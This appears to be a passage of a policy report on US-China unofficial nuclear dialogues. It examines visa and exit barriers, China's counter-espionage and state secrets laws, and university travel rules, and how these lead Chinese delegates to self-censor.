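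The evidence that retired officials face their own travel limits comes mainly from testimony. Jia Qingguo's 2024 proposal covered them, but he did not cite a rule. One published rule, reported by the Chinese state-run news site Huanqiu, bars officials who resign from taking related commercial jobs for two years, or three if they held senior posts. It is meant to stop them from selling their influence, and does not cover unpaid talks with foreigners or officials who retire rather than resign.

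### Getting into the United States

Getting an American visa can take longer than all the Chinese paperwork. Beijing Normal University estimates five working days for the public notice, seven to ten for approval and about seven for a new passport, or roughly four weeks in all. It advises staff to allow at least eight weeks for a US visa, and ten in busy periods, because applicants must book an interview and cannot control its date. A scholar with neither a passport nor a visa therefore needs about three months. The university accepts applications as late as two months before departure, which is probably too late for a first trip to the United States.

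Under Obama, the United States and China began issuing each other's citizens ten-year visas, which made it much easier for scholars to accept late invitations. The first Trump administration then cancelled some Chinese scholars' visas. The Cato Institute commentary retells two of these cases from American press reports. Zhu Feng, a specialist on the South China Sea at Nanjing University, was about to board his flight home when two FBI agents demanded his passport and crossed out the visa without explanation. Wang Wen of Renmin University learned by email that his visa had been cancelled. The US embassy told him he could apply for a single-entry visa if he disclosed 15 years of travel, and he refused.

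The FBI was apparently looking for academics in contact with Chinese intelligence. That concern has some basis in these dialogues, since one of the regular Chinese institutions reportedly belongs to the Ministry of State Security. But Zhu told The New York Times that when a national security official comes to his office, "I have no way to kick them out." If few prominent scholars can refuse such visits, contact alone is weak evidence that someone is a spy. Screening for contact is also likely to exclude the people American organisers want, those who know most about official thinking. According to the Cato commentary, policy conferences are an unlikely place for serious espionage. This is plausible, though its author is a regular guest at such conferences and supports open exchange.

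In a chapter of *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020), a review of the nuclear dialogues by participants from both countries, Yao wrote that US visas had become harder to get, that several Chinese participants "were harassed at U.S. airports", and that those who got in faced new security restrictions. She wrote that participants worried more about their personal safety and became less enthusiastic about continuing.

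Yao, a retired Chinese general, gives no names, dates or numbers and has reasons to put some of the blame on Washington. However, an American source supports the general picture. Some years later, Chinese former officials and experts told CSIS that they feared border officers would stop them and interrogate them about their links to the Chinese government. Almost every Chinese participant in a security dialogue has such links, so it is hard to see how they could answer safely. Zhang adds that many scholars in China were wary of the visa cancellations and of the China Initiative, a federal campaign against Chinese espionage that he regards as racial profiling.

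China also refused a visa to Michael Pillsbury, a critic of Beijing at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. A Chinese official he knew suggested that this was retaliation for the American visa cancellations.

### Why Americans hesitate to go to China

Americans worry more about being able to leave China than about getting in. CSIS reports that former US officials and experts became less keen to travel after China detained two Canadians from 2018 to 2021 and barred some US citizens from leaving the country. One of the Canadians, Michael Kovrig, was a former diplomat who worked for the International Crisis Group, a research organisation on conflict. Many American participants in Track 2 dialogues have very similar careers.

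The risk to an ordinary academic seems low. The US-China Education Trust's *Resource Hub for U.S. Academic Travel to China* (2026), a guide for American students and scholars, calls exit bans on academics rare, though it describes China's use of them as opaque and hard to predict. It cites surveys by Sheena Chestnut Greitens and Rory Truex of more than 500 scholars who study China. About 9 per cent said they had been "invited to tea" (questioned by the authorities), and 5 per cent reported trouble getting a visa. The most common problem the guide lists was being denied access to archives, which 26 per cent of those who had done archival research reported.

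These figures are only partly reassuring for a security dialogue. The guide is meant for people in the humanities and social sciences, and it warns that work on security or governance may attract closer scrutiny. People whom China has sanctioned and businesspeople with legal cases in China are at greater risk, and scholars of Chinese heritage often report more informal scrutiny than others. A retired American official who has worked on Taiwan does not face the same risk as a historian. The surveys also count only what happened to people, but the decision to travel depends on the worst that could happen, and the possibility of two years in detention will weigh heavily even if the odds are tiny.

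US security clearance checks can also discourage Americans from attending dialogues in China. Time in China does not disqualify anyone from a clearance, according to the Education Trust, but it can make the process slower and more complicated. Applicants should be able to account for all their time there, with dates, places and, if possible, American witnesses. Many US institutions also restrict money from Chinese government-backed talent programmes. A young nuclear analyst who hopes to work at the Pentagon therefore has good reason to decline an invitation to a dialogue in Beijing.

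By contrast, China has made it easier for Americans to enter the country and attend dialogues in Beijing. Since 2023, they have generally needed fewer documents for a visa, and in November of that year Xi announced a goal of bringing 50,000 Americans to China over five years. These changes do little for anyone who fears an exit ban.

### Both sets of barriers together

To attend a meeting in Hawaii, a Chinese delegate needs permission from his employer and then from American border officers. Each barrier makes the other worse. A Chinese university takes months to process a trip, so a cancelled American visa cannot be replaced in time. Questioning at the airport is also riskier for a scholar who has spent weeks collecting approval signatures, because he will have to explain it in the talk after his return.

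However, travel trouble cannot be the whole reason the nuclear Track 1.5 series stopped. According to Roberts's volume, the series held 11 meetings in Beijing and 11 in Hawaii. The last Beijing meeting took place in 2017, but Chinese delegates still flew to Hawaii in April 2018 and June 2019. The meetings that did not require them to cross the American border ended first. Yao's account of the airports may help explain why fewer senior people came to the last Hawaii meetings, but it cannot explain why the Chinese side did not host the next one at home.

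The barriers probably did more damage to personal ties. Yao credits the old series with building trust and professional respect by bringing almost the same group together about twice a year. CSIS later found that relationships between American and Chinese counterparts were generally shallower than before 2017. It blames both the pandemic and the shrinking number of channels, so travel fears account for only part of the change. Some Chinese experts also told CSIS that they were spending more of their time on dialogues with other countries, especially in the developing world, where Beijing sees more room for progress. At a university like Nankai, where departments must stay within an annual limit on trips, a visit to Brazil can take the place of one to Washington.

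CSIS reports that mutual wariness moved many meetings online or to third countries, but gives no count. The nuclear experts met by video in September 2020, with about a dozen people from each side. A meeting in a third country avoids the American border and the fear of a Chinese exit ban, but the Chinese delegate still needs a work passport, an approved itinerary and, where no visa is required, an exit certificate. An online meeting requires none of these documents, though the delegate still needs approval to join.

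## The 2023 counter-espionage law and the secrecy rules

A Chinese delegate whose paperwork is in order can still break the law by what he tells Americans during the meeting. The two laws that matter most are the counter-espionage law and the state secrets law. The first, which China's legislature passed in 2014 and revised in April 2023, covers passing information to foreigners. The second, which it revised in February 2024, covers what officials may classify and who must protect it. Much of what worried foreign businesses about the two revisions was already in Chinese law.

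### What counts as espionage

Under Chinese law, a person can commit espionage without contact with a spy agency. The 2014 counter-espionage law already covered stealing, spying out, buying or illegally providing "state secrets or intelligence" in collusion with any foreign institution, organisation or individual. An American think tank is a foreign institution, so a Chinese scholar who illegally gave it state secrets could be guilty of espionage.

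The revision added a catch-all to the offence of espionage. In the National People's Congress's English translation, *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), Article 4 covers "any other document, data, material or article related to national security or interests". The Chinese text uses "security and interests", so it might not cover a document that touches only on China's interests. The law defines neither term. The revision also added cyberattacks on state bodies, coercing officials into changing sides, and going over to a spy organisation.

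The documents, data, materials and articles in the 2023 wording are things a person can hand over or send. A spoken remark fits better under "intelligence", a word already in the 2014 law. In The China Project's *Should you be frightened by China's revision to the anti-espionage law?*, Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, cited a definition from China's Supreme People's Court, under which intelligence means matters of state security and interests that "are either not yet public or should not be made public". A delegate who only talks therefore faces nearly the same legal risk as before 2023, and the new wording matters more to someone who circulates a paper or a dataset.

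The change is smaller than it looks, even for papers. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *The revised PRC Counter-Espionage law* (2023), notes that a 2001 court interpretation already allowed judges to convict someone for giving foreigners unmarked material if he knew, or should have known, that it concerned national security. The firm concludes that the new wording arguably did not change which acts are crimes.

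The revision added penalties for espionage that falls short of a crime. Under Article 54, The China Project reports, state security officers can warn an individual or detain him for up to 15 days, and may also fine him. The 2014 law allowed 15 days' detention for obstructing investigators or illegally holding secret documents, among other things, but not for minor espionage itself. A&O Shearman notes that the law does not specify what a person must have known or intended to incur these penalties, and suggests that something like negligence might be enough. The new penalties may be the change that matters most to a scholar at a dialogue, because he could be detained for up to 15 days for an honest misjudgement about what he may share.

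The word "collusion" gives a Chinese delegate little protection. The 2017 implementing rules for the 2014 law define it as planning espionage with foreigners, taking their money or instructions for it, or getting their help to carry it out. Each definition assumes that espionage is taking place, so none helps to decide whether an ordinary conversation counts. An American host who pays a delegate's air fare, for example, has funded espionage only if the conversation was espionage.

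### Searches, exit bans and employers

Most of the investigative powers are also older than 2023, although some were in lower-ranking rules rather than in the law itself.

| Subject | 2014 law | Rules issued before the revision | 2023 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Officers can read or take them, with approval | | Adds data; sets the level of approval; limits the search to the task |
| Phones and computers | Officers can inspect them | | Adds programs; sets the level of approval |
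| Summons for questioning | None | | Up to 8 hours, or 24 in complex and more serious cases |
| Leaving China | None | 2017: officers can bar espionage suspects | Officers can bar suspects; the ministry can also bar Chinese citizens who might do harm abroad |
| Employers | Must educate and mobilise staff | 2017: officers can call in negligent managers. 2021: employers bear the "main responsibility" | Must take precautions; stricter duties for "key entities" |

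The exit bans apply more broadly to Chinese delegates than to foreign ones. State security officers at provincial level or above can have border officers stop anyone suspected of espionage from leaving, whatever their nationality. A&O Shearman does not consider this new, because the 2017 rules contained a similar power and China's exit and entry law of 2013 already allowed officers to stop foreign criminal suspects. The Ministry of State Security can also bar Chinese citizens who are not suspected of espionage if they "may" harm national security or cause significant losses to national interests after leaving the country. Neither the 2014 law nor the 2017 rules contained this power.

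The ministry could therefore keep a professor at home because it expected him to say too much in Honolulu. It would probably seldom need to, since his university can refuse to approve the trip. Exit bans are common in other fields, however. Safeguard Defenders, a rights group in Madrid, counted at least 15 Chinese laws that allow them by July 2023, and estimated that the bans affect at least tens of thousands of people at any one time.

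Employers' security duties grew in stages. The 2014 law required organisations to educate their staff about national security. Ministry of State Security provisions issued in April 2021 gave each organisation the main responsibility for its own precautions against espionage. They also let the ministry draw up lists of companies and organisations susceptible to foreign infiltration, according to Global Times' *China adopts new anti-espionage regulation* (2021). The 2023 law turned this into a system of "key entities vulnerable to espionage", which must assign counter-espionage duties to named departments and staff and supervise former employees who are still in a confidentiality period. The law names no key entities, but military academies and nuclear weapons institutes are obvious candidates. A manager at such a body who approves a meeting with Americans takes a risk under both this law and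 the university rules on foreign contacts.

Daum thinks the security services already had enormous discretion and that legislators, in revising the law, "doubled down on that, rather than fixing the problem". A&O Shearman finds the new law somewhat less opaque than the old one because it gathers scattered rules in one place and sets some limits, such as the cap on questioning. Neither account supports the idea that talking to foreigners became a crime in 2023.

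### The secrets law of 2024

NPC Observer, a website that tracks China's legislature, compares the 2010 law, the 2023 draft and the final text in its chart *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024). All three define a state secret as a matter that bears on national security and interests, that officials have classified through a legal procedure, and that only a limited number of people may know for a set period. They also list the same categories, including diplomacy, national defence and the armed forces, and major decisions on state affairs. Party matters count too if they meet the definition.

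A delegate cannot easily look up what is secret. Under classification rules in force since May 2025, officials classify information using catalogues that list each secret matter, its level, how long it stays secret and who may know it. The Central Military Commission sets the catalogue for military matters. The law requires the catalogues to be announced only "within the relevant scope", so a retired officer may remember part of one, but a university professor has probably never seen any. If investigators suspect a leak, the national or provincial secrecy office decides whether the information was secret, so a delegate may get a definite answer only after he has spoken.

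Lawyers' summaries overstate some of the changes. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) lists a society-wide duty to protect secrets among the significant revisions, but the 2010 law already put that duty on citizens. It also says that a party body now determines what a state secret is. The revised law puts this body in charge of strategy and major policy, but the state secrecy administration and the Central Military Commission still define what is secret. In practice, the party can presumably overrule either.

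The changes for former staff matter more to the dialogues. The 2010 state secrets law already required people with access to secrets to get approval to go abroad, and after leaving their posts they faced a cooling-off period that limited what jobs they could take. The 2024 law also limits travel abroad during that period and adds an explicit duty to keep secrets after it ends. In the South China Morning Post, Phoebe Zhang's *China to tighten its state secrets law* described the draft as banning unapproved foreign travel by staff with access to secrets, even for a time after they retire, but only the part about former staff was new. The law does not set the length of the cooling-off period, and the Central Military Commission makes separate secrecy rules for the armed forces. Two retired officers with similar careers could therefore face different limits, and their American hosts would not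 know why only one could come.

Article 64 concerns work secrets, which are not state secrets but which officials must still protect. The draft defined them as matters whose disclosure would hinder an organisation's work or harm national security or the public interest. The final version is vaguer. It covers anything an organisation produces or obtains in its work whose disclosure would have "certain adverse effects", and leaves the details to separate rules. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* also notes the lack of a clear definition.

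According to Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, civil servants have had to protect work secrets since the Civil Servant Law of 2005, and the new article mainly concerns government bodies, not the general public. But the article applies to "organs and units", which the secrets law defines as state bodies and any organisation that handles state secrets. A university that does classified research could fall under this definition, as could many of the institutes that send delegates to the nuclear dialogues.

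### Three remarks at a dialogue

Suppose a retired missile officer and a university professor from China attend a Track 2 meeting in Honolulu.

A Chinese officer at an unofficial dialogue can safely repeat a passage from a defence white paper. Under the secrets law, information stops being secret once an organisation officially publishes it. The State Council's (2024) implementing regulations also forbid organisations to classify anything they are legally required to make public. The counter-espionage law's new catch-all for documents related to national security has no exception for published ones, so read literally it covers white papers. But the offence is providing such documents illegally, and neither law forbids sharing a white paper. The officer takes a risk only if he also explains what the paper leaves out.

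Next, both delegates give a personal estimate of how many nuclear warheads China has. If the officer once knew the real number, the law clearly covers him, because his "estimate" would be a military secret in rounded form. The professor has only read foreign estimates and looked at satellite images, and officials have not classified his guess. But the size of the arsenal is "not yet public", so an accurate guess might count as intelligence. Another article that was not in the 2010 law requires organisations to guard data that becomes secret when combined. It is aimed at organisations, not at a professor using published sources, but it rests on the principle that harmless pieces of information can add up to a secret. The law is too vague to tell whether the professor has committed an offence.

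Finally, each of them describes a dispute between the foreign ministry and the military over joining arms control talks. The secrets law covers secrets in major state decisions and in foreign affairs, so an officer who heard the argument in a classified meeting has disclosed a state secret. If nobody classified the discussion, it could still be a work secret, because revealing the dispute to foreigners would probably have "certain adverse effects" on the ministry. The professor has probably done nothing wrong if he pieced the dispute together from rival articles in Chinese journals, but if a friend in the ministry told him privately, he has passed on something that "should not be made public". An investigator would have to question him to find out how he knew, and the law allows that.

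The 2010 secrets law, with the same categories, and the 2001 court interpretation were already in force when Chinese participants described such internal debates in Honolulu in June 2011. They took a legal risk similar to the one they would take now, so the wording of the law explains little of the loss of candor since. Changes in enforcement, or in how much participants fear it, could explain more.

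### Warnings and detentions

In 2024, senior US State Department officials accused the Ministry of State Security of frightening academics away from American programmes. One said the ministry had "called out academic exchanges as an example of foreign espionage activities", and that Chinese academics had cancelled their participation as a result (Han, *Beijing has impeded efforts to increase academic exchanges*). The officials also said that China's law on foreign NGOs, in force since 2017, had left fewer people willing to work with American partners.

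These officials had an incentive to blame Beijing, and they were describing exchange programmes rather than security dialogues. The cancellations are still the most direct evidence that the ministry's warnings change what academics do. They suggest that the warnings reduce attendance, but they are not evidence that people who attend say less.

The ministry had expressed similar concerns before the law changed. When it issued its 2021 provisions, a senior official told Xinhua that foreign intelligence agencies and "hostile forces" had stepped up their infiltration and were stealing secrets from a growing number of sectors, as Zhang Zhihao (2021) reported in *Security officials release anti-espionage regulations*. Members of the public can also earn money by reporting suspicious activity, and a campaign that began in 2017 offered up to 500,000 yuan, about $73,000. Chinese citizens have had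 a legal duty to report espionage since at least 2014. That duty covers members of the same delegation, so participants in a dialogue could have to report their colleagues even if they don't want to.

At the CPPCC session of March 2024, Jia Qingguo asked the authorities to clarify the counter-espionage law. He wrote that they had issued no implementing rules explaining what information people may legally collect and how, according to Zhou, in *'Confusion' over China's spy laws could be deterring foreign students*. Jia was trying to bring foreign students back to China, and he blamed the lack of rules for misunderstandings abroad, not for fear among Chinese scholars. His request still shows that someone who follows these matters closely thought the law was unclear. Japan's foreign ministry likewise warns its citizens that it is unclear which organisations and people count as spies, and that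 the authorities may interpret the law in unpredictable ways.

The detention most closely related to unofficial dialogues is that of Dong Yuyu, a senior columnist and editor at Guangming Daily, one of the Communist Party's main newspapers. Officers seized him on 21 February 2022 at a Beijing hotel restaurant while he was having lunch with a Japanese diplomat, whom they also detained. His family made the case public in April 2023, after he had been held for more than a year on suspicion of espionage. According to The China Project, the authorities were treating his meetings with foreign diplomats and journalists as evidence that he was an agent of Japan or the United States. His family said such meetings had been a normal part of his job for decades.

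Dong's family is the main source for this account, and outsiders cannot weigh the evidence against him. But his contacts resemble those of many people who attend unofficial dialogues, and a Chinese scholar who reads about him will easily see the resemblance. Officers also detained him more than a year before the revised law took effect, so they did not need its wider definition of espionage.

Other well-known cases from the same period are weaker evidence of danger to people who take part in the dialogues. In March 2023, officers detained a foreign businessman, an executive of the Japanese drug company Astellas, for espionage as he was about to fly home. The Chinese ambassador to Tokyo called the case "a spy incident" that touched on China's national security. In April 2023, a court sentenced the activists Xu Zhiyong and Ding Jiaxi to long prison terms for subversion over their work within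 China. The Taiwanese politician Yang Chih-yuan faced a charge of secession.

### Beijing's reasons

Chinese officials present the revision as a response to more foreign spying. Wang Aili, of the legislature's legal affairs commission, called the situation "grave" and said traditional and non-traditional threats were combining, according to Cao (2023) in China Daily. For the law's first anniversary, Global Times (2024) described cases of foiled espionage, including one it attributed to Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, and argued that the revision made clearer which activities are lawful.

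Outsiders cannot check most of these cases, but the underlying concern is reasonable. American and British intelligence services recruit foreigners who have access to secrets, as China's do, and a nuclear dialogue brings a dozen such people together in one hotel. The Beijing and Hawaii series would have looked suspicious to any counter-intelligence officer because the Pentagon paid for almost all of it and the American organisers briefed US military commands afterwards. The series was not a spying operation, and the Chinese host institutions knew what kind of meeting it was. But the Americans were openly trying to learn things that Beijing had not published, which the definition of intelligence covers.

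American officials acted on the same fear when they cancelled the visas of Chinese scholars who had been in contact with Chinese intelligence. Both governments have reason to suspect some contacts but little ability to tell in advance which ones. China's law leaves that judgment to security officers, whose mistakes mostly harm the Chinese participant.

### Prosecutions over remarks at a dialogue

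The public record is an unreliable guide to whether China has ever prosecuted someone for a remark at an unofficial dialogue. Daum notes that the authorities handle national security cases more secretively than others, and Dong's family waited more than a year before speaking out. Fifteen days of detention for a minor offence might never become public. American organisers would notice only that a regular participant was missing from the delegation list, which could equally mean that he had retired or that his employer had refused permission.

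The law could be a strong deterrent even if there has never been such a case. Participants who fear it avoid risky remarks, and employers who fear it do not send people likely to make them, so there is little left to prosecute. But the absence of cases would also fit the simpler explanation that participants keep quiet because their superiors expect them to, and rarely think about espionage charges. Interviews with former participants could help distinguish between these explanations, though people still living in China could hardly answer freely.

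The 2023 revision came too late to have caused the decline that Santoro saw in 2018. Several security measures from 2017 fit the timing better. That year China adopted a National Intelligence Law, its foreign NGO law took effect, the State Council issued the implementing rules for the counter-espionage law, and the reward campaign began. Together these could have made Chinese experts and their employers more cautious by 2018. But relations with Washington were also deteriorating at the time, and no participant's account links the change in the nuclear talks to these measures.

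The revision's own effect on candor is even harder to measure. The nuclear Track 1.5 series had ended before the revised law came into force. The Chinese delegates were reticent in Shanghai eight months after it took effect, but by then they had also been through a pandemic and five years of worsening relations.

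## Talking points and self-censorship in the meeting room

Members of a Chinese delegation can all sound alike even when nobody has told them what to say. Some bring talking points that they or their employers prepared or cleared before the meeting. Others censor themselves because they know which remarks could cause trouble at home. American participants can rarely tell which they are hearing. The published Chinese rules allow an employer to check what a scholar plans to say, put a colleague in charge of the scholar on the trip, and demand a written account afterwards, but they contain no talking points for security dialogues.

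### Before the meeting

Some Chinese universities check social scientists' talks in advance, including those given off campus. Under Xi'an Jiaotong University's *近期关于进一步加强意识形态有关工作的通知* (2019), a notice on ideological work, scholars who speak off campus must submit a form with the title and a summary to their school's party committee, which decides whether they may give the talk. The propaganda department receives the form for its files. The form covers seminars and forums as well as lectures, and does not distinguish Chinese audiences from foreign ones.

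The Communication University of China's rules on philosophy and social science events, *中国传媒大学举办哲学社会科学报告会、研讨会、讲座、论坛管理办法*, require the host to find out a speaker's political leanings and the main points of his remarks before inviting him. The host can seek the consent of the party organisation at the speaker's workplace, and may not invite anyone whose leanings are "wrong". The same rules forbid anyone to hold such an event in a personal capacity, the capacity in which all participants in unofficial dialogues speak. At Xi'an Jiaotong, under rules from 2017, the party secretary of each school answers for its events, and the university disciplines organisers who skip the procedure if the event has a "bad political influence".

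These rules were probably written for lectures to students rather than closed meetings with a dozen foreigners, and no form can cover the answer to an unexpected question. Their effect on a dialogue is therefore likely to be indirect. A scholar who has submitted a summary has a reason to stay close to it, and if all the delegates' papers have gone through the same kind of checks, their opening statements will tend to be similar.

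The pledges that staff sign before going abroad apply more directly to what they say in meetings. The *行前教育承诺书* (2023) of China University of Petroleum in Beijing requires travellers to say nothing at official activities that conflicts with the state's foreign policy, to avoid activities that may touch on sensitive political questions, and to ask the head of the delegation or the local Chinese embassy before speaking to journalists. Each school briefs its travellers face to face, including on patriotism, and they sign the pledge in person.

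Read literally, this pledge would bar a professor from telling Americans that his government was wrong to refuse arms control talks, and might bar him from even describing a colleague's doubts. It covers "official activities", which may leave out a conversation over dinner, but a cautious traveller would be unlikely to rely on that.

Other universities ask for less. Anhui Normal University's *因公出国（境）行前教育书* (2018) tells travellers to be measured in what they say. Beijing Institute of Technology's *学生出国（境）外事纪律承诺书* (2025), a pledge for students, bans remarks that harm the honour of the country or the university. A student could politely question a policy without breaking that pledge. None of these universities regularly takes part in the nuclear dialogues, and the rules of the military academies and weapons institutes are not public.

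### The code on contact with foreigners

People who met foreigners were expected to watch their words long before these pledges. According to Zhang, the State Council's 1981 code, which forbade personal relations with foreigners, was meant to prevent corruption and leaks and to stop individuals from voicing opinions that might damage China's image. The party gradually added the code to its own disciplinary rules, so a member who breaks it can face party punishment as well as trouble at work.

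In April of the same year, informed sources described to a foreign newspaper an internal directive telling Chinese people to shun social contact with foreigners. It warned that foreigners were dangerous because they were constantly seeking information, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Chinese are told to shun contact with foreigners* (1981). This may or may not have been the same document. The warning would also apply to an American delegate at a nuclear dialogue, who is there to seek information.

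The code was already decades old when Chinese participants began to describe internal debates to Americans, so it cannot by itself explain why they later stopped. Officials can enforce it when they choose, and there are signs that they now choose to do so more often. In 2018, for example, the Yunnan Academy of Social Sciences reminded its scholars of their duty to study the secrets, national security and counter-espionage laws before they travelled or met foreigners.

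The party also tightened political discipline further when it revised its disciplinary regulations in December 2023, according to Xinhua's *CPC releases revised regulations on Party disciplinary action* (2023). The regulations (CPC Central Committee, 2023) require every party member to stay confident in China's path, theory, political system and culture. Officers and senior professors are very often members. A member who tells foreigners that a major policy is failing could struggle to show that he has kept this confidence, though the requirement is so general that its effect depends on who applies it.

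### Colleagues and reports

At China University of Petroleum, the head of the delegation is in charge for the whole trip, and members need the head's permission to leave the group or arrange to meet someone. They also have to go out in pairs, much like the scholars Jia Qingguo described, so another delegate will hear most of what a member says to an American.

The best evidence of how the presence of peers affects what Chinese participants say comes from *Think Tanks* (2019), a chapter in a volume from the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. It draws on 2018 interviews with 17 analysts from 11 think tanks in Washington and New York. All but one were China specialists, and about half had served in the US government. According to the chapter, Chinese participants are afraid to say anything in front of their peers that could get them into political trouble at home.

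Participants usually write a report afterwards. China University of Petroleum requires one within a month, and travellers who miss the deadline may have trouble getting reimbursed or going on another trip. Beijing Institute of Technology gives its students 15 days, and Anhui Normal University gives staff one week. The host of a conference at Peking University's School of International Studies has two months to file an academic summary. These written rules cover trips and conferences, but a Chinese scholar told one of the American analysts that someone writes a report after every meeting between an American expert and a Chinese counterpart.

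Having to report on meetings makes it hard for delegates to protect one another. If five people attend a meeting and each may have to describe it, a delegate who leaves out a colleague's indiscretion risks someone else mentioning it. A delegate may therefore keep quiet in the meeting even if he does not suspect any colleague of disloyalty.

Like the Chinese participants, the American organisers briefed their government, and a dialogue that nobody reported would be of little use to either side. Reports can even give a Chinese scholar a reason to speak, because they are one way to get an American argument in front of an official. How reporting affects what scholars say depends largely on whether the report records what the Americans said or what the writer's own colleagues did.

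### What deviation can cost

The education ministry has circulated *违反高校教师职业行为十项准则典型案例*, a collection of cases in which universities punished teachers for misconduct. One lecturer made "erroneous remarks" in several classes in September 2019, including some about history. He received a severe party warning and lost the right to teach, recruit graduate students or seek promotion for 12 months. Another posted and shared "erroneous" comments on Weibo and Twitter in 2019 and 2020. He lost his party membership and was removed from teaching and supervising graduate students.

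In the first case, the university also punished the lecturer's superiors. It made the school's leaders write a self-criticism and barred the dean, the party secretary and a deputy dean from that year's awards. Such penalties give deans a reason to send abroad only people who will not embarrass them.

Neither case involved a dialogue with foreigners, and both men spoke to much larger audiences than any dialogue has. The cases show what universities can do to a scholar over his words, but not how often they do it. Scholars also face pressure in routine evaluations. According to Zhang, 2016 ministry guidelines made compliance with the party's narratives part of how universities assess academic staff.

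Wang Wen of Renmin University writes that Chinese scholars avoid international debates on sensitive subjects because it is hard to use language that foreigners can relate to while keeping to the official narrative. Chen Wenling has proposed that the authorities tolerate some mistakes in remarks abroad, which implies that they tolerate too few now. Both were writing for Chinese readers and arguing that China should be heard more widely, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem for an American audience. However, neither was writing about nuclear talks.

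### Telling China's story

Official policy also gives Chinese scholars the task of speaking for their country in these meetings. In 2015 the State Council issued a plan to build "new types of think tanks with Chinese characteristics". Its third article calls think tanks an important carrier of soft power and says they should take part in public diplomacy, present a good image of socialist China and strengthen the country's international voice. The plan also calls for Chinese think tanks to bring in more foreign experts and open branches abroad, and for simpler rules on exchanges.

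Xi Jinping told a meeting of Chinese philosophers and social scientists in 2016 that China was best placed to interpret its own practices, but that its scholars could not get their case across and nobody listened when they tried. The usual slogan for fixing this is "tell China's story well". Several Chinese commentators have since called international conferences a battleground of narratives.

Scholars still have this assignment. In December 2025, Foreign Minister Wang Yi addressed people from the "diplomatic, theoretical, and propaganda fronts" together and called the occasion both a seminar and a mobilisation meeting (*Upholding the Scientific Guidance of Xi Jinping Thought on Diplomacy*, 2025). The theorists would have included some foreign policy scholars.

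An advocate may well believe what he says, but his job is to persuade, and admitting doubt weakens his case. The 2015 plan therefore gives Chinese experts a reason to be less open about their doubts, even as it calls for them to attend more international meetings.

### What participants noticed

Many of the analysts in the Hoover interviews said that dialogues on cyber policy, nuclear policy and other subjects continued but had seemed less open and productive over the previous few years, and that several had shrunk or stopped. One analyst had turned away from Track 2 meetings because the Chinese participants offered little more than what he called the "Xi catechism", and said nothing interesting even in private. Another had given up many joint events because the speakers, agenda, topics and writing all had to fit the Chinese narrative. A third, back from a conference in Beijing, said that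 Chinese scholars there showed little interest in proposing ideas for cooperation, and attributed this partly to the tension between the two countries.

Some Chinese visitors also arrived with barely disguised "shopping lists" of questions, which the Americans presumed officials in Beijing had set. The lists became more common before summits and high-level visits. If the Americans were right, these visitors had instructions about what to ask as well as what to say, and information flowed mostly one way.

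These are Americans' recollections, gathered for a study of Chinese influence on American think tanks, a subject that may have encouraged them to dwell on complaints. According to the chapter, candor was difficult long before Xi and Chinese participants had routinely used talking points, so the claim is that a familiar problem got worse. Still, the accounts of 17 experienced people are harder to dismiss than one person's, and the interviews took place in the year to which Santoro dates the decline in the nuclear talks.

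Participants told CSIS some years later that both governments had become less interested in new ideas for solving problems between them. In China, an expert who proposes something new without official interest runs a professional risk, because others may see it as a departure from the party line. This suggests a cause of self-censorship beyond the 1981 rules and today's pledges, which forbid certain remarks. A scholar will take some risk to make an interesting remark if an official wants to hear how the Americans react, but he gains nothing from taking the same risk if no official is interested.

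### What a script costs the listener

Some arithmetic makes the loss clearer. The figures are purely illustrative, since nobody has measured how often Chinese participants confirm claims that are untrue.

Suppose an American thinks there is a 50% chance that China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first is unconditional, as Beijing claims. She asks a Chinese expert who knows the subject. A candid expert would affirm the claim 90% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false, because candid people can also be loyal or misinformed. In 100 such conversations, the claim would be true in 50, producing 45 affirmations, and false in 50, producing 15. Hearing an affirmation therefore raises her estimate to 45 out of 60, or 75%.

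If a listener thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, hearing a fully scripted expert affirm it leaves her belief at 50%, because the expert would affirm it equally often if it were false. Most real participants probably fall somewhere between fully scripted and fully candid. An expert who would affirm the claim 95% of the time if it were true and 75% of the time if it were false raises her belief only to about 56%.

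| Expert | Affirms if true | Affirms if false | Her belief if he affirms | Her belief if he does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Partly scripted | 95% | 75% | about 56% | about 17% |
| Fully scripted | 100% | 100% | 50% | Never happens |

The last column helps explain why Americans keep going to disappointing meetings. When a partly scripted expert declines to affirm the claim, he shifts his American counterpart's belief almost as much as a candid expert would. But he declines in only 15 conversations out of 100, compared with 40 for the candid expert. She may have to sit through several rounds to hear this happen once, and she has to know the script well enough to notice it.

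A larger delegation helps only if its members answer independently. If five partly scripted experts independently affirmed the claim, her belief would rise to about 77%, roughly the level one candid expert would produce. If the five had agreed on their answer beforehand, they would count as one expert, and her belief would stay at about 56%. Chinese participants in the nuclear series held coordination sessions before meetings, though they may not have fixed every answer.

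### What a scripted delegation can still reveal

A participant who reliably repeats the official position is a good source on what that position is. Suppose the American wants to know whether Beijing has changed its line on arms control talks, and again starts at 50%. A scripted participant might voice the new line 95% of the time if it has changed and 5% if it has not. Hearing it would raise her belief that the line has changed to 95%, far more than hearing it from a candid scholar with his own opinions could. The benefit is smaller in practice because Beijing usually publishes its line sooner or later, but early notice has some value to a government.

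Conversation outside the formal sessions may also survive. CSIS found that breakthroughs often come over meals and coffee or on walks, which fits what Santoro and Gromoll saw in the nuclear series. One reason for doubt is the analyst who got nothing interesting in private. Another is that the CSIS dialogue covered farming and climate, on which leaders in both countries had said they wanted to cooperate. People can probably relax more easily when discussing those subjects than when discussing nuclear weapons.

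Americans recite positions too, as they often did in the nuclear dialogues. *Trying Times for Track II Diplomacy*, a 2022 China Focus essay, argues that pressure from both governments has made independent dialogue very difficult, and that Americans who seem too sympathetic to China, or too keen to talk to Chinese counterparts, attract suspicion at home. According to the Hoover chapter, an American think-tank centre in Greater China sometimes kept sensitive political subjects out of its public events to protect its position there. CSIS also sees an incentive in both capitals to look tough.

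American caution also limits what the Chinese side learns, but probably less than Chinese caution limits what Americans learn. A Chinese analyst who hears only the official American view in a meeting can read the opposing views in congressional testimony and American journals that evening.

### Scripted or convinced

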